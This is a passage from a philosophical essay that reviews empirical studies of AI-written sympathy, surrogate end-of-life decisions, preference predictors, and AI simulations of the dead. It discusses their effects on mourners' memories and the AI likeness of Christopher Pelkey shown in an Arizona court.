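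A supporter of the outcome claim can reply that lying has bad results in the long run, and Rubin and colleagues offer some evidence for this. Some participants who received a reply labelled as human suspected, without prompting, that an AI had helped write it. The more they suspected this, the less empathic they found the reply. In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Anat Perry, one of the researchers, worries that sincerity will seem to disappear once people assume that every message comes from an AI. If so, a hospital that secretly automated its condolences would also harm people who write their own, because bereaved families would begin to doubt those letters too. But the evidence is only a correlation. Participants may have found a reply hollow first and for that reason guessed, correctly, that a machine was involved.

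### Choosing a person and rating the machine higher

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided which replies each participant saw, but Wenger and colleagues let people choose and labelled both sources truthfully. In their first study, 152 people imagined themselves in twenty painful situations. In one, you go to visit your father to tell him at last how much you care about him, and you find an ambulance at the house because he has died in his sleep. Participants wrote three words about how they felt, chose a card from either a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and rated the reply they received. They chose the human deck 57 per cent of the time but rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale.

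Two further studies, with about 200 students each, found the same pattern. Students chose the human deck 58 per cent of the time in the first and 62 per cent in the second. In the second, the human replies came from a collection that earlier researchers had selected for quality, and the AI's lead in the ratings shrank to about 0.2 points. In the last study, 148 people each described six good and bad experiences from their own lives, knowing that they would later receive real replies to two of them from the source they had chosen. They chose a human 58 per cent of the time, and again rated the AI's replies higher, by about a quarter of a point.

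Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". It is a paradox only if people want nothing from sympathy except good words. A widow can think the printed verse in one card is better than her neighbour's clumsy note in another and still be happier to have the note. On this reading, people choose the human deck because they care who is speaking, which is what we would expect if the constitutive claim were true.

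The preference was mild, though, since indifference would give 50 per cent, and about a quarter of the people in the first and last studies chose the AI most of the time. Some may have been curious about both decks. The ratings also have a weakness, because people rated each source only when they had asked for it. Someone who chose the AI for a problem at work and a human for a bereavement was giving them different tasks.

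The studies also test the explanation discussed earlier for gifts and eulogies, that people value them as evidence of effort. Participants felt more comforted and cared for when they thought the writer had made an effort, and in the two student studies perceived effort mattered more for human replies than for AI replies. But they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, although a language model can produce such a reply in seconds. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as if the AI were a person. If participants believed that the AI had made an effort for them, their good opinion of its replies rested partly on a mistake. If they only meant that the replies were long and detailed, we can learn little about effort from the ratings.

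### Prejudice or the perception of a wrong

An experiment can measure people's aversion to machine deciders, but it cannot show whether that aversion is a prejudice or the correct perception of a real wrong. A similar experiment in 1950 would probably have found that people objected to women deciding about surgery, but that would not have justified keeping women out of operating theatres. Acceptance proves equally little, because people have become used to many arrangements that wronged them. Wenger and colleagues mention evidence that good experiences with AI make people less averse to it, which could mean either that people are overcoming a prejudice or that they no longer notice a loss.

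If an "AI" label lowers ratings because readers notice that nobody is sympathising with them, it should lower ratings of empathy more than ratings of unrelated qualities. In the experiment on medical advice, the label lowered ratings of reliability about as much as ratings of empathy (*d* = 0.28 and 0.27), and had no effect on how easy readers found the advice to understand. This looks like a general distrust of machines, although readers who could not check the advice may have had good reason to judge its reliability by its source.

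Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that people react more to a perceived lack of sympathy than to general distrust. In their studies, the label's effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This makes sense if people are objecting to a false claim. "I can see why your brother's silence upset you" may be a good observation whoever wrote it, but "my heart aches for you" is untrue if the writer feels nothing. General distrust would not explain why the kind of reply mattered so much. Both explanations may be true, since a patient asking about a rash and someone in distress want different things from a reply.

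### What would count against the constitutive claim

High ratings for unlabelled AI messages do not refute the constitutive claim. Weizenbaum had already granted that a computer might reach correct decisions. Someone can likewise grant that a computer writes beautiful condolences and still hold that they are not really condolences, or are worth less, if nobody is offering them. The lower ratings for messages with an "AI" label fit the constitutive claim but do not prove it, because someone who holds only the outcome claim can count the lost comfort as a bad result to weigh against the better words.

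When an act's meaning depends on convention, an experiment could produce evidence against the claim. Suppose that bereaved people knew their friends had used a machine to write letters of condolence, had thought about what this meant, and valued the letters as much as any others. It would then be hard to insist that a condolence needs a human author. Existing experiments have instead found that people rate a machine's sympathy lower when they know it came from a machine, but they do not show whether people would still do so after reflection or after years of receiving such letters.

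Other versions of the claim could hold even if nobody objected to machines making these decisions. Susienka argues that a defendant is owed recognition as a person. Someone may be owed something without wanting it or noticing that they haven't received it, so a survey of how defendants feel about machine judges could neither prove nor refute her argument.

These experiments also lack a useful comparison with human substitutes, to whom the constitutive objection to a bought apology applied as well. They compare a machine only with a person who wrote the words himself. Researchers could add a third label, saying that the sender had paid an assistant to write the letter. If readers valued that letter as little as one from a machine, their complaint would be that the sender had left the work to someone else, and using a machine would be no worse than using a secretary. The Vanderbilt student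 who objected that the sender had not taken the time to write could have said the same about a press officer's draft.

The participants' situation also differed greatly from bereavement. Those who imagined finding an ambulance at their father's house were soon imagining another misfortune. Even those who described events from their own lives got replies from a stranger or a machine. Letters of condolence usually come from people who knew the dead man or know his daughter, and the constitutive claim is most plausible for these letters. An uncle's letter matters to the daughter partly because he has lost a brother. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how an AI's sympathy would compare with that of someone who already has a relationship with the recipient.

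## What people who face these decisions report

Most participants in those experiments judged invented decisions or replies from strangers. A relative who has agreed to end someone's treatment may think about it for years. Interviews and surveys can show how such decisions affect the people who make them, and whether patients care more about who decides or about getting the treatment they would have chosen.

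### What deciding does to relatives

Wendler and Rid (2011), in *Systematic Review*, gathered 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates, people who had made treatment decisions for an adult who could not. Most of the decisions concerned the end of life, and most surrogates answered questions about them months or years later. In the 11 studies that measured the effects numerically, at least a third of surrogates had suffered emotionally from making the decisions. The other 29 studies, which used interviews and similar methods, found this among many or most surrogates. The harm was often substantial and typically lasted for months, sometimes years. Surrogates most often described stress, guilt, and doubt about whether they had chosen rightly. In nine of the studies, a few surrogates also mentioned benefits, such as satisfaction or having supported the patient.

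These studies could not always separate the effect of deciding from the effect of losing someone. A widow who sleeps badly six months after agreeing to end her husband's treatment might have slept just as badly if his doctors had decided. In nine of the studies, fewer than half of the people approached responded, and another nine did not give a response rate, so the true proportion could be higher or lower. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, a study of surrogates in intensive care, describes them as at high risk of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress, but says only that deciding may be part of the cause.

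Giving relatives more support has had disappointing results so far. *Care intervention on psychological outcomes among patients admitted to intensive care unit* reviews 13 randomised trials of help for surrogates, including consultations with ethics or palliative care staff. The help made no consistent difference to depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress.

However, surrogates in Wendler and Rid's review frequently said that it helped to know which treatment the patient would have wanted. This is a reason to develop preference predictors even if relatives go on making every decision. The daughter might find it easier to live with having turned off the ventilator if the program had predicted that her father would want that. But a prediction may not comfort her as his own words would. If the program put the probability at 85 per cent, she would also know there was a 15 per cent chance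 he wanted to go on.

### French and American parents

To learn whether making the decision is itself harmful, researchers need to compare people who suffered the same loss but did not all make the decision. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) compared parents of newborn babies in intensive care. Doctors at the American hospital asked parents whether to withdraw life support, while doctors at the French hospital decided themselves and assumed the parents' consent. The study analysed 19 interviews, nine American and ten French, with parents whose babies had died after such a decision. The researchers first contacted the parents two or three months after the death.

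In these interviews, the American parents, who made the decision themselves, fared worse than the French parents, whose doctors decided for them. The Americans often spoke of guilt. One mother felt she had "played a part in an execution". Another kept asking herself "what if", and said her son would still be alive if the ventilator had stayed on. No French parent expressed guilt, even indirectly. The French parents also tended to see the withdrawal as an end to their baby's suffering, while the Americans found little meaning in it.

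Most of the American parents seemed satisfied to have taken part in decisions about treatment, but they also wished they had not had to make this one. The French parents were just as ambivalent. Several were glad that the doctors had decided, while others minded that nobody had asked them. One mother said she preferred the doctors to decide, but also that they "shouldn't be the only persons to say to stop". Parents in both countries wanted to know what was happening to their child.

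Nineteen interviews cannot show that the right to decide caused the difference. The French doctors gave parents less information, partly to protect them from uncertainty. The American parents faced more changes of medical staff and received less emotional support. They also had less choice than they felt they had, because doctors often offered to withdraw treatment when the baby was very likely to die anyway. The interviews came from a larger project. Orfali and Gordon's *Autonomy Gone Awry* had already used that project to compare the two systems, and found that French parents were more satisfied with their babies' care and coped better with a death. It could not establish whether a better-organised American hospital would have helped parents just as much.

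Botti and colleagues therefore added three experiments. In one, 177 students at Cornell University imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. Some of them chose whether to continue her treatment. Others read that the doctors had decided to withdraw it, and only some of these students learned that there had been an alternative. Across the experiments, people felt worse when they saw themselves as the cause of what happened. Because the researchers assigned students to these groups at random, differences between French and American hospitals cannot explain the result. Imagining Julie's death is very different from losing a child, but the results agree with the interviews, which were with parents who had lost one.

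This is good evidence for one part of Danaher's case for handing over tragic choices, that people can suffer less if they do not decide. It is weaker evidence that a machine would bring the same relief. The French parents trusted doctors who had treated many dying babies. One mother, herself an intensive care nurse, said she knew nothing about neonatology and did not want to risk contradicting a specialist. A parent who thought of a program as a mere calculator might find its verdict harder to accept.

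The French parents also never had to delegate the decision, because it was not theirs. The daughter, however, might feel guilty about leaving the ventilator decision to the program. A rule that took the choice away from every family would prevent this guilt, but it would not help relatives who wanted to decide.

Most families seem to want to share the decision with a doctor. In *Families' Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making*, a survey of 60 people in Japan, 43 per cent wanted to decide equally with the doctor. Another 27 per cent wanted to decide after hearing the doctor's opinion, and 25 per cent wanted the doctor to decide after hearing theirs. Only one person wanted to decide alone. A program could give an opinion, but it couldn't take half of the responsibility as a doctor can. If the daughter used one without a doctor's help, she would still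 bear the responsibility alone, which seems to be what troubles people most.

### Whom patients want to decide

The burden on relatives would matter less to this argument if patients did not want them to decide. Wendler, Wesley and colleagues surveyed 1,169 hospital patients for *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions*. Among the 229 who had already named a surrogate, 78 per cent wanted that person to decide for them if they lost capacity, and 22 per cent wanted their doctors to. Among 822 who, like the daughter's father, had not named anyone, 66 per cent wanted their family to decide and 34 per cent their doctors, so a hospital that turned to the family would have gone against the wishes of about a third of them.

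The most common reason patients gave for choosing relatives was that their loved ones knew which treatment they would want. That reason is about accuracy, and relatives' predictions are wrong in about a third of cases. A supporter of the outcome claim could say that many of these patients didn't know this and might choose a good predictor if they did. That may be true, but people do not always give their real reason in a questionnaire. A man who simply wants his wife to decide may write "She knows what I want" because it is easy to write. Researchers could test this by telling patients how often relatives are wrong and asking them to choose again.

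Patients seem to want more than treatment decisions that match their own preferences. In *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity*, Rid, Wesley and colleagues (2014) found no clear majority of patients who put this or any other single goal first. They recommend that doctors record how patients want decisions to be made, as well as which treatments they want.

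In a 1992 study, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues came closer to asking whether patients would accept a choice that did not match their wishes. They asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue treatment if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and then how much freedom a surrogate should have to override that instruction if doing so was in the patient's best interests. About four in ten would allow none, and about three in ten would allow complete freedom.

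A man who lets his wife overrule him for his own good may still object if she misremembers what he said. But if he has given her complete freedom, her decision to depart from his instructions is not necessarily an error, although a study of surrogates' accuracy would count it as one. For such patients, the accuracy these studies measure matters less than it appears to.

The patients who would allow no freedom matter too. If most patients prefer that relatives decide, a hospital has a reason to ask relatives when it knows nothing else. That is no reason to impose a relative on a patient who wanted a doctor or a program to decide, because the decision concerns his own life and his wish should count for more than the survey. Criminal sentencing is different because the question is what a court owes the defendant, and a survey of defendants' wishes cannot settle that.

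### What people say about using machines

In 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Most were willing to let AI play some part in forecasting the weather or developing medicines. But about three-quarters thought it should have no part in advising people about their faith in God, and about two-thirds said the same of judging whether two people could fall in love. These answers suggest that many people object to AI in personal matters but not in all matters. The answers don't show why, and people might respond differently about a decision involving a ventilator, which is both medical and personal.

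For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans and asked them to imagine helping a hospital committee decide who should receive a kidney. In one case, they chose between a patient with one dependant who would gain about ten years of life and a patient with no dependants who would gain about twenty. Twelve chose the patient with the dependant. One of the twelve said they "wouldn't sleep well after making this decision", even though both patients were imaginary.

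Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously and under close human oversight. Some hoped it would avoid biases they noticed in themselves, such as a parent's sympathy for other parents. One wanted to "do what the computer says, and not have to feel regret or guilt", but expected this relief only if the computer weighed the criteria fairly, and also wanted human oversight. Another found the possible loss of empathy the most frightening thing about using AI. Four changed their minds during the interview about which facts should count, so their first answers to a survey might not have reflected their considered views.

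In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that might one day speak for patients. They built it for advance care planning, in which people record their wishes about treatment before they lose the capacity to decide. Fifteen people in Singapore, all over 40, told the agent about their values and then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they said whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart, then saw the agent's recommendation and the reasons for it.

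Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent. This figure is much higher than relatives' accuracy but not comparable with it, because it includes nine cases in which the agent recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen and the participant then accepted its answer. The agent matched people's original choices in only 56 cases, or 75 per cent. Always naming the more common choice in each situation would have matched 53, a figure calculated from the participants' recorded answers.

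The nine changes of mind may have happened because the agent's explanation helped people understand what they wanted. One woman said it gave her words for what she was feeling. But people may instead have deferred to a fluent paragraph about themselves. In that case, a hospital that consulted the agent years later would be following wishes the agent had partly suggested. Two participants complained that the agent went along too readily with whatever they told it.

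People also disagreed about whether such an agent should ever decide. One man had agreed with the agent in four of the five situations, but he called life support "a very painful decision" and concluded that "the bot cannot make it". His objection resembles the constitutive claim, since he thought the decision was unsuitable for a machine because it was painful, not because the agent was inaccurate.

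Others saw the machine's lack of emotion as an advantage. One man wanted an unbiased AI that would "remove the emotion part", though he still wanted a person to make the final decision. A woman who had seen other people live with heart failure and lung disease would trust the agent before a doctor, and sometimes before relatives "that want you to live no matter what". Her worry about relatives is realistic, since another participant recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but that in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor something else.

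Six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. They might reasonably accept a machine that they would reject if they had a daughter who could decide for them. But one woman who trusted the agent because she had trained it herself still wanted another person to witness what she had done. She found it "so cold when it's just me and the bot".

One widow chose resuscitation in four of the five situations, although she did not think it was very effective. She wanted her children to know that someone had tried, so that they would not feel guilty. For her, sparing her children was part of getting the right treatment. This is a problem for the earlier calculation of what a human decision is worth, which treated the patient's interest in the right treatment as separate from the relative's interest in making the decision. If the daughter's father felt the same way as this widow,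 his daughter's distress would matter for his sake as well as hers. That might be a reason to let her decide or to spare her the decision, depending on which would be harder for her to live with.

A machine can also help patients make their own decisions in advance, which leaves less for anyone to decide later. For *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) built a planning website in Taiwan with AI assistants that ask people about their values, answer their medical questions and explain the consequences of each choice. Twelve people compared versions of the site with and without the assistants. With the assistants, they knew more, felt more confident in their decisions and explored their own values better, and 92 per cent preferred having them.

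A social worker told the researchers why this exploration matters. One patient had said nothing during a consultation and chosen every treatment. The family was shocked and kept asking questions until they learned that the patient wanted to die with dignity. The patient then quickly signed a new form. Without those questions, the hospital would have had a clear written instruction that was wrong, and a program that followed it would have made the wrong decision.

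Petersson, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department*, interviewed 18 staff connected to two Swedish emergency departments. Their county council had developed a program to predict whether a patient would die within 30 days of a visit. Some compared such a prediction to a death sentence. They feared that colleagues would stop treating a patient because of the program's estimate, or gradually lose the skill to judge for themselves. They wanted the program to support physicians' decisions, and thought physicians would still have to see, hear and touch the patient.

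But they also hoped it would make care more humane. They said emergency staff concentrate so much on test results and saving lives that they can overlook a dying person's pain and fear. A warning on the screen might prompt a doctor to relieve those symptoms, or to help the patient go home instead of dying in a lift or an X-ray room. One participant thought the prediction might give younger doctors the confidence "to say the difficult things". The machine would give doctors more opportunity to respond to suffering if the hospital had the time and beds to act on its warnings. Several staff doubted that it did.

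None of them had used the program, and the kidney and advance care planning studies also relied on imagined cases. Someone who says a computer would relieve her guilt is predicting her own feelings, and she may be wrong. Interviews with families months after a program chose a relative's treatment would be much better evidence, but the only parents in these studies who had lived with someone else's decision had let a doctor decide.

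## Simulations of the dead at home and in court

Hospitals do not seem to have let a program choose an unconscious patient's treatment yet, but many mourners already talk with simulations of the dead, which are AI systems built from a dead person's messages, voice or images. After her father's death, the daughter in the ventilator case could give his old messages to a program that would answer her as if it were him. Part of her remembering, and perhaps of her mourning, would then depend on a machine. Because mourners already use these systems, researchers can ask them what has happened to them, not just what they imagine would happen.

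### How a simulation invents a memory

Simulations differ mainly in whether they play back what someone recorded or generate new sentences. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* describes two services that play back recordings. HereAfter AI records people telling stories about their lives, and the program later retrieves answers to their relatives' questions. StoryFile does much the same with video. The father would have had to make these recordings while he was alive. His daughter would hear only things he had said, though a clip could mislead her if the program played it in answer to a different question.

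In other simulations, a language model composes every reply. A company may train the model further on the father's messages, or the daughter may open an ordinary chatbot and type in a description of him, with his favourite phrases and some family stories. Either way, the model produces words likely to follow from what it has received, and it keeps no separate record of what really happened. If she shows it a photograph of a beach and asks whether he remembers that day, it may produce a fond story about sandy sandwiches because that is a likely reply from a father, even if nobody told it about the day. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) concludes that such systems will inevitably attribute words to the dead that they never said.

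Spitale and Germani report that some of these services cost a few dollars a session and that Chinese companies will make a photograph move and speak for about three dollars, although an elaborate video version can cost thousands.

### Twenty-six mourners in China

Li and Lan (2026), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed 26 people in China for *Remember You*. All had talked to a simulation of a dead person for at least a month, and two had done so for two years. The researchers found them on social media sites where people discuss digital mourning, spoke to each for between 40 minutes and an hour, and sorted the answers into themes. Twenty of the participants were women, and the oldest was 40. Half had simulated a grandparent and seven a parent. The other six had simulated a boyfriend, an uncle, a brother, a teacher, a friend and a celebrity. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose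 chatbot.

Making a simulation took effort. One woman wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love, and a man supplied his friend's habitual phrases. Participants also decided what to leave out. One told the chatbot about her grandmother's illnesses and youthful regrets but withheld anything she thought would shame the family. When a reply sounded wrong, people usually corrected it and carried on. One woman told her simulated father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man excused his simulated uncle's memory lapses because his uncle had been old.

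Most participants said that the conversations brought them relief. They could talk at any hour without wearing out their friends. A friend of one grieving granddaughter had told her that what was done was done. Another woman felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the simulation, it felt as if her grandmother were forgiving her, and she felt better even though she knew that this was not real. The daughter might want the same experience after turning off the ventilator. If only the person wronged can forgive, the woman was not actually forgiven, but feeling forgiven may still have done her good.

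Participants also described changes in how they remembered the dead. One said that vague memories of her grandmother had grown stronger. Li and Lan did not set out to check whether the memories were accurate, and a memory can become more vivid without becoming more accurate. The woman who corrected her simulated father said that she would gradually forget his stern side, because she did not want him to become like that.

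In one case, a 29-year-old woman showed an old photograph to a simulation of her dead grandmother. The reply described a windy day when her grandmother told her to wear her scarf and she wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman had no clear memory of this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the program had made it up. She could no longer ask her grandmother. The program had only the information she had given it, so it probably made up the scene, though a plausible guess of this kind will sometimes be right.

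### Ward's argument about distorted memory

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion" in her 2026 paper *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*. According to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), she defines it as a simulation's misrepresentations becoming part of someone's memory of a dead person. At worst, they replace earlier memories.

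Ward's argument depends on how hard it is to tell a simulated father's replies apart. Some may repeat what he wrote, others may extend his opinions to a new question, and others may be invented, but all come in the same voice. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. Because the familiar parts are right, you accept the unfamiliar parts too, and you can't tell from the text which of those, if any, are invented. She adds that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models and the abilities of a source that responds to them. Grief can also impair their judgment.

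The daughter might reply that she only wants to feel close to her father and isn't looking for information. Ward thinks this would not protect her, because if she asks the simulation about today's news, she still comes away with a belief about what her father would have thought of it.

This seems right, and it shows why knowing that the program isn't really her father is not enough. Readers of historical novels know they are reading fiction but can still come to believe an invented detail about a real king. The woman with the photograph suspected that the program might have invented the scarf, but she couldn't rule out that the memory was real.

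### Whether photographs and relatives do the same

Ward accepts that memory is unreliable even without machines. In Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?*, a memory scientist sees no reason why memories of a dead relative should be more reliable than any others. A daughter may hear an uncle's story so often that she comes to remember an event she never saw, and family albums contain far more birthdays than quarrels. Ward therefore needs to explain why simulations deserve special concern.

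She answers that photographs make no new claims about a person. An album can give the daughter a one-sided picture of her father, but it can't add an afternoon that never happened. This is true only if nobody has altered the photographs. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* describes an experiment in which 200 volunteers looked at 24 images. A few minutes later, some saw the same images again, while others saw versions that AI had altered, turned into videos or generated from scratch. Those who saw the originals twice had a few false memories, and those who saw any of the AI versions had significantly more. A service that makes a dead man's photograph move and speak may therefore carry some of the same risk as a chatbot.

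Relatives are harder to distinguish from simulations, because they too can make things up. But if an uncle says that her father once swam across a lake in winter, she knows the story comes from her uncle. She can ask him whether he was there, or check with her aunt. A simulation tells the same story in the first person, as if her father were speaking, and nobody who knew him has vouched for it.

Some evidence also suggests that conversation with a machine is an especially effective way to plant a false memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then had them answer questions, five of which were misleading. People questioned by a chatbot running on a language model formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as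 people who filled in a survey. A week later, the chatbot group had just as many false memories and was still more confident in them than the control group was in its own. *Slip Through the Chat* reports another experiment, in which 180 people read an article. Some then read a misleading summary of it, while others discussed it with a misleading chatbot. Both produced false memories, but the chatbot produced significantly more.

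Neither experiment included a person telling the same falsehoods, so neither shows that a simulation distorts memory more than a relative does. The researchers also planted the errors, and the participants had only just seen the video or article. The daughter would be trying to remember a man she had known all her life, so she would be better able to catch mistakes but would also have a stronger wish to believe the pleasant ones.

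Obvious mistakes may do little damage. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, an interview study, one participant expected to find a simulation ridiculous if it differed greatly from their memories of the dead person. Some of Li and Lan's participants drew back when a reply contradicted what they knew. Small, plausible inventions are more likely to be believed because nothing prompts anyone to question them.

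Ward says the risk depends on design, so developers could reduce it. A program could give the date of the message behind each reply and label everything else as invented, much as Marchegiani's search tool would show a family the patient's own words. A label would have told the woman with the photograph that the scarf was not in any record. The program could also talk about the father in the third person, although people who try such programs often address them as if the dead person were there. But Hulick (2026), in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*, reports a small study suggesting that a simulation feels real because it fits emotionally, even when it gets facts wrong. If so, customers who want comfort may not pay for reminders that the program is guessing, and companies may have little reason to add them.

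### Avatars in grief therapy

Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy*, argue in detail for simulating the dead, but only under a therapist's supervision. They contrast a man who creates an avatar of his dead mother on his own with one whose therapist suggests that he talk to an avatar for a week, keep a journal and discuss it at their next session. Only the second man is receiving therapy in their sense, and his therapist can stop the exercise if it goes badly.

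Spitale and Germani start from the theory that healthy grieving moves back and forth between facing the loss and rebuilding a life. Keeping up a bond with the dead, for instance through dreams or by talking at a grave, can be part of facing the loss. They cite a finding that nearly 96 per cent of people keep up such a bond. Many hide it because they fear that others will think them unwell.

Therapists already use such bonds in the "empty chair" exercise, in which a patient talks to the dead person as if he were in the room, then changes places and answers for him. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that an avatar could give those answers and make the dead person's presence feel stronger. A therapist might start with a letter to the dead person, go on to the empty chair, and introduce an avatar only when the patient was ready. Some patients might use an avatar early in their grief and gradually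 give it up.

In the ordinary exercise, the daughter has to work out what her father would say about the ventilator and then say it herself, whereas an avatar would do this for her. Hatherley and colleagues recognise the difference and think an unexpected reply might help or harm a patient. When Christi Angel talked to a simulation of her dead partner, one of its replies was that he was in hell. As a practising Christian, she found this very distressing.

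Their other proposal, which leaves more of the work to the mourner, is that creating an avatar could itself be therapeutic, like drawing the dead person or filling a memory box. If grief is a form of attention, as Cholbi argues, the daughter might grieve well by deciding how her father talked and which of his contradictions to keep. But present services mostly offer a menu of ready-made traits, which leaves her little to decide.

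Hatherley and colleagues then answer five objections.

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| People may rely on avatars to avoid their feelings, which would disrupt natural grieving | Doctors already prescribe antidepressants to grieving patients; what matters is whether a treatment works, not whether it is natural |
| Avatars may deceive people into thinking that the dead are still here or care about them | Users typically know that it is make-believe, and the exercise works partly because it feels real; therapists can exclude patients at risk |
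| Companies profit if users become addicted | Drug companies have similar incentives, and regulation can manage them |
| Simulating the dead may violate their privacy or dignity, or misrepresent them | Actors who play dead people take liberties too, and private therapy does not need an exact replica |
| A therapist could use a deepfake to appear as the dead person, with less risk of a harmful reply | The patient has no part in making a deepfake, and a therapist cannot match a model trained on the dead person's own writing |

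The reply about deception has some support from people who have used simulations. Joshua Barbeau, who made one of his dead fiancée, said he knew intellectually that it was not her. But Rebecca Nolan was building a simulation of her father when she learned that her mother was dying, and part of her hoped that if it worked she would not have to lose her mother as well. Hatherley and colleagues admit that the line between make-believe and belief can blur for people in such distress, which is one reason they want a therapist involved.

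The comparison with drugs also helps the critics, because it justifies using avatars only if they work. Hatherley and colleagues accept that there is not yet enough evidence to say whether avatars help, harm or make no difference. They cite no trial comparing grief in people who used a simulation with grief in similar people who did not. The treatment studies they cite tested older methods, including one open trial of the empty-chair technique. They argue only that researchers should test avatars, not that clinics should use them now.

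Ward's objection differs from all five of these. Hatherley and colleagues treat misrepresentation mainly as a possible wrong to the dead, while Ward worries about its effect on the memories of the living. Supervision is also less useful against false memories than against delusion. A therapist can notice if the daughter starts to believe that her father is alive, but can't tell her which stories about him are invented, because the therapist never met him. Her uncle would be much better at identifying the invented stories.

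Therapy might even require an inaccurate simulation. Hatherley and colleagues would let an avatar of an abusive parent leave out the parent's hostile language if this helped a patient forgive. Muldoon, in *Should AI be allowed to resurrect the dead?*, describes a Chinese woman he calls Roro who did something similar without a therapist. In her childhood, care had often come with criticism. She created a gentler and more attentive version of her dead mother on a platform called Xingye, and found it healing. Since she made the changes herself, she knew what they were, at least at the time. Someone who forgives an edited version of a parent has not yet forgiven the real parent, but may find it easier to start.

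### Consent and control

Roro's chatbot was public, so her followers could talk to it too. Spitale and Germani report that the ethicists Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska have proposed a principle of "mutual consent". Under their proposal, a person would ideally agree to be simulated before dying, though at a minimum the next of kin should agree, and nobody should have to talk to a simulation without agreeing too. A University of Cambridge summary describes an imagined service called MaNana that lets people simulate a grandmother who never consented. It also describes how a dying person might leave a simulation as a farewell gift to relatives who are not prepared to grieve in this way.

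Spitale and Germani would also limit the data, purposes and behaviour of a simulation, require clear disclosure, and put the family or estate in charge. The EU's data protection regulation is little help because it does not cover the data of the dead. Family control is also difficult because families disagree. A daughter may want to talk to a simulation of her father every evening, while his brother finds the idea grotesque.

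In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined what 93 products disclosed publicly about consent, objections and control of data. Fifty-three products concerned dead people and 17 dead pets, while the rest were related tools, such as those that copy a living person's personality or voice. Eighty-two products had little public information about consent or authority, 82 had little about how anyone could object, and 77 had little about how to delete or export data. Shi and DiFranzo read only public material, so some companies may have better procedures than they disclose.

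They argue that permission at the start is not enough, because a company may change its model, control may pass to a relative, and strangers may circulate the result. They would give affected relatives a way to object to a simulation or correct it, but would not give each relative an equal veto. When fans of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang made an AI video of him, his parents said that it "exposed scars".

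Consent does not solve Ward's problem, because a simulation could give the daughter a false memory of her father even if he had been delighted with the idea.

Regulators also have to decide which products to cover. Some people have proposed treating simulations as medical devices that a professional would prescribe, but this would not cover most of Li and Lan's participants, who used an ordinary chatbot. China has instead made rules for human-like AI services in general, and Muldoon names Xingye as one of the products that prompted them. The rules took effect in July 2026. That month, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that ByteDance, which makes Doubao, was about to withdraw its human-like custom agents. A rule meant to protect mourners could therefore take away a simulation that one of them relied on.

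### Christopher Pelkey's statement to the court

In May 2025, an AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey, who had died in a road-rage incident, addressed an Arizona court at the sentencing of the man who killed him. Spitale and Germani recount that his family, who wanted him to speak for himself, used AI to make a video in which he appeared to deliver a victim impact statement, the account of a crime's effects that a court hears before passing sentence. The likeness spoke forgivingly to the courtroom and the defendant, and the judge remarked that he "loved that AI". Spitale and Germani say this is believed to be a legal first.

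Pelkey could not have written or approved the statement, because it was about his own death. Whether a relative wrote every line or a program suggested some of them, his family chose to present it in court, and only living people could answer for it. Answering for a simulation's words is harder when it responds to questions. Also in 2025, the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI recreation of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, whose parents had made it as part of their campaign for gun control. Parents can approve a script in advance, but an interviewer's question may produce an answer that nobody in the family has considered.

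Because Pelkey's statement is forgiving, it is especially important to know who was speaking. Relatives can forgive a killer for what he has done to them, but many people would say that only the dead man could forgive his own death. If that is right, the video could at most convey what Pelkey would have said, which his family may have known very well. A surrogate who makes a similar judgement about a patient tells the doctors what she thinks he would have wanted. A relative could likewise have told the judge, "I believe Chris would have forgiven him." The video presented such a belief as Pelkey's own statement, with nothing to show that it was somebody's belief about him. Ward objects to something very similar in simulations at home.

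Another family might be certain that a dead man would have wanted the longest possible sentence, and make an equally lifelike video of him asking for it. Most people would probably think this unfair to the defendant, so they cannot defend the Arizona video just because its words were kind. A court should at least make clear to the defendant whose opinion it is hearing.

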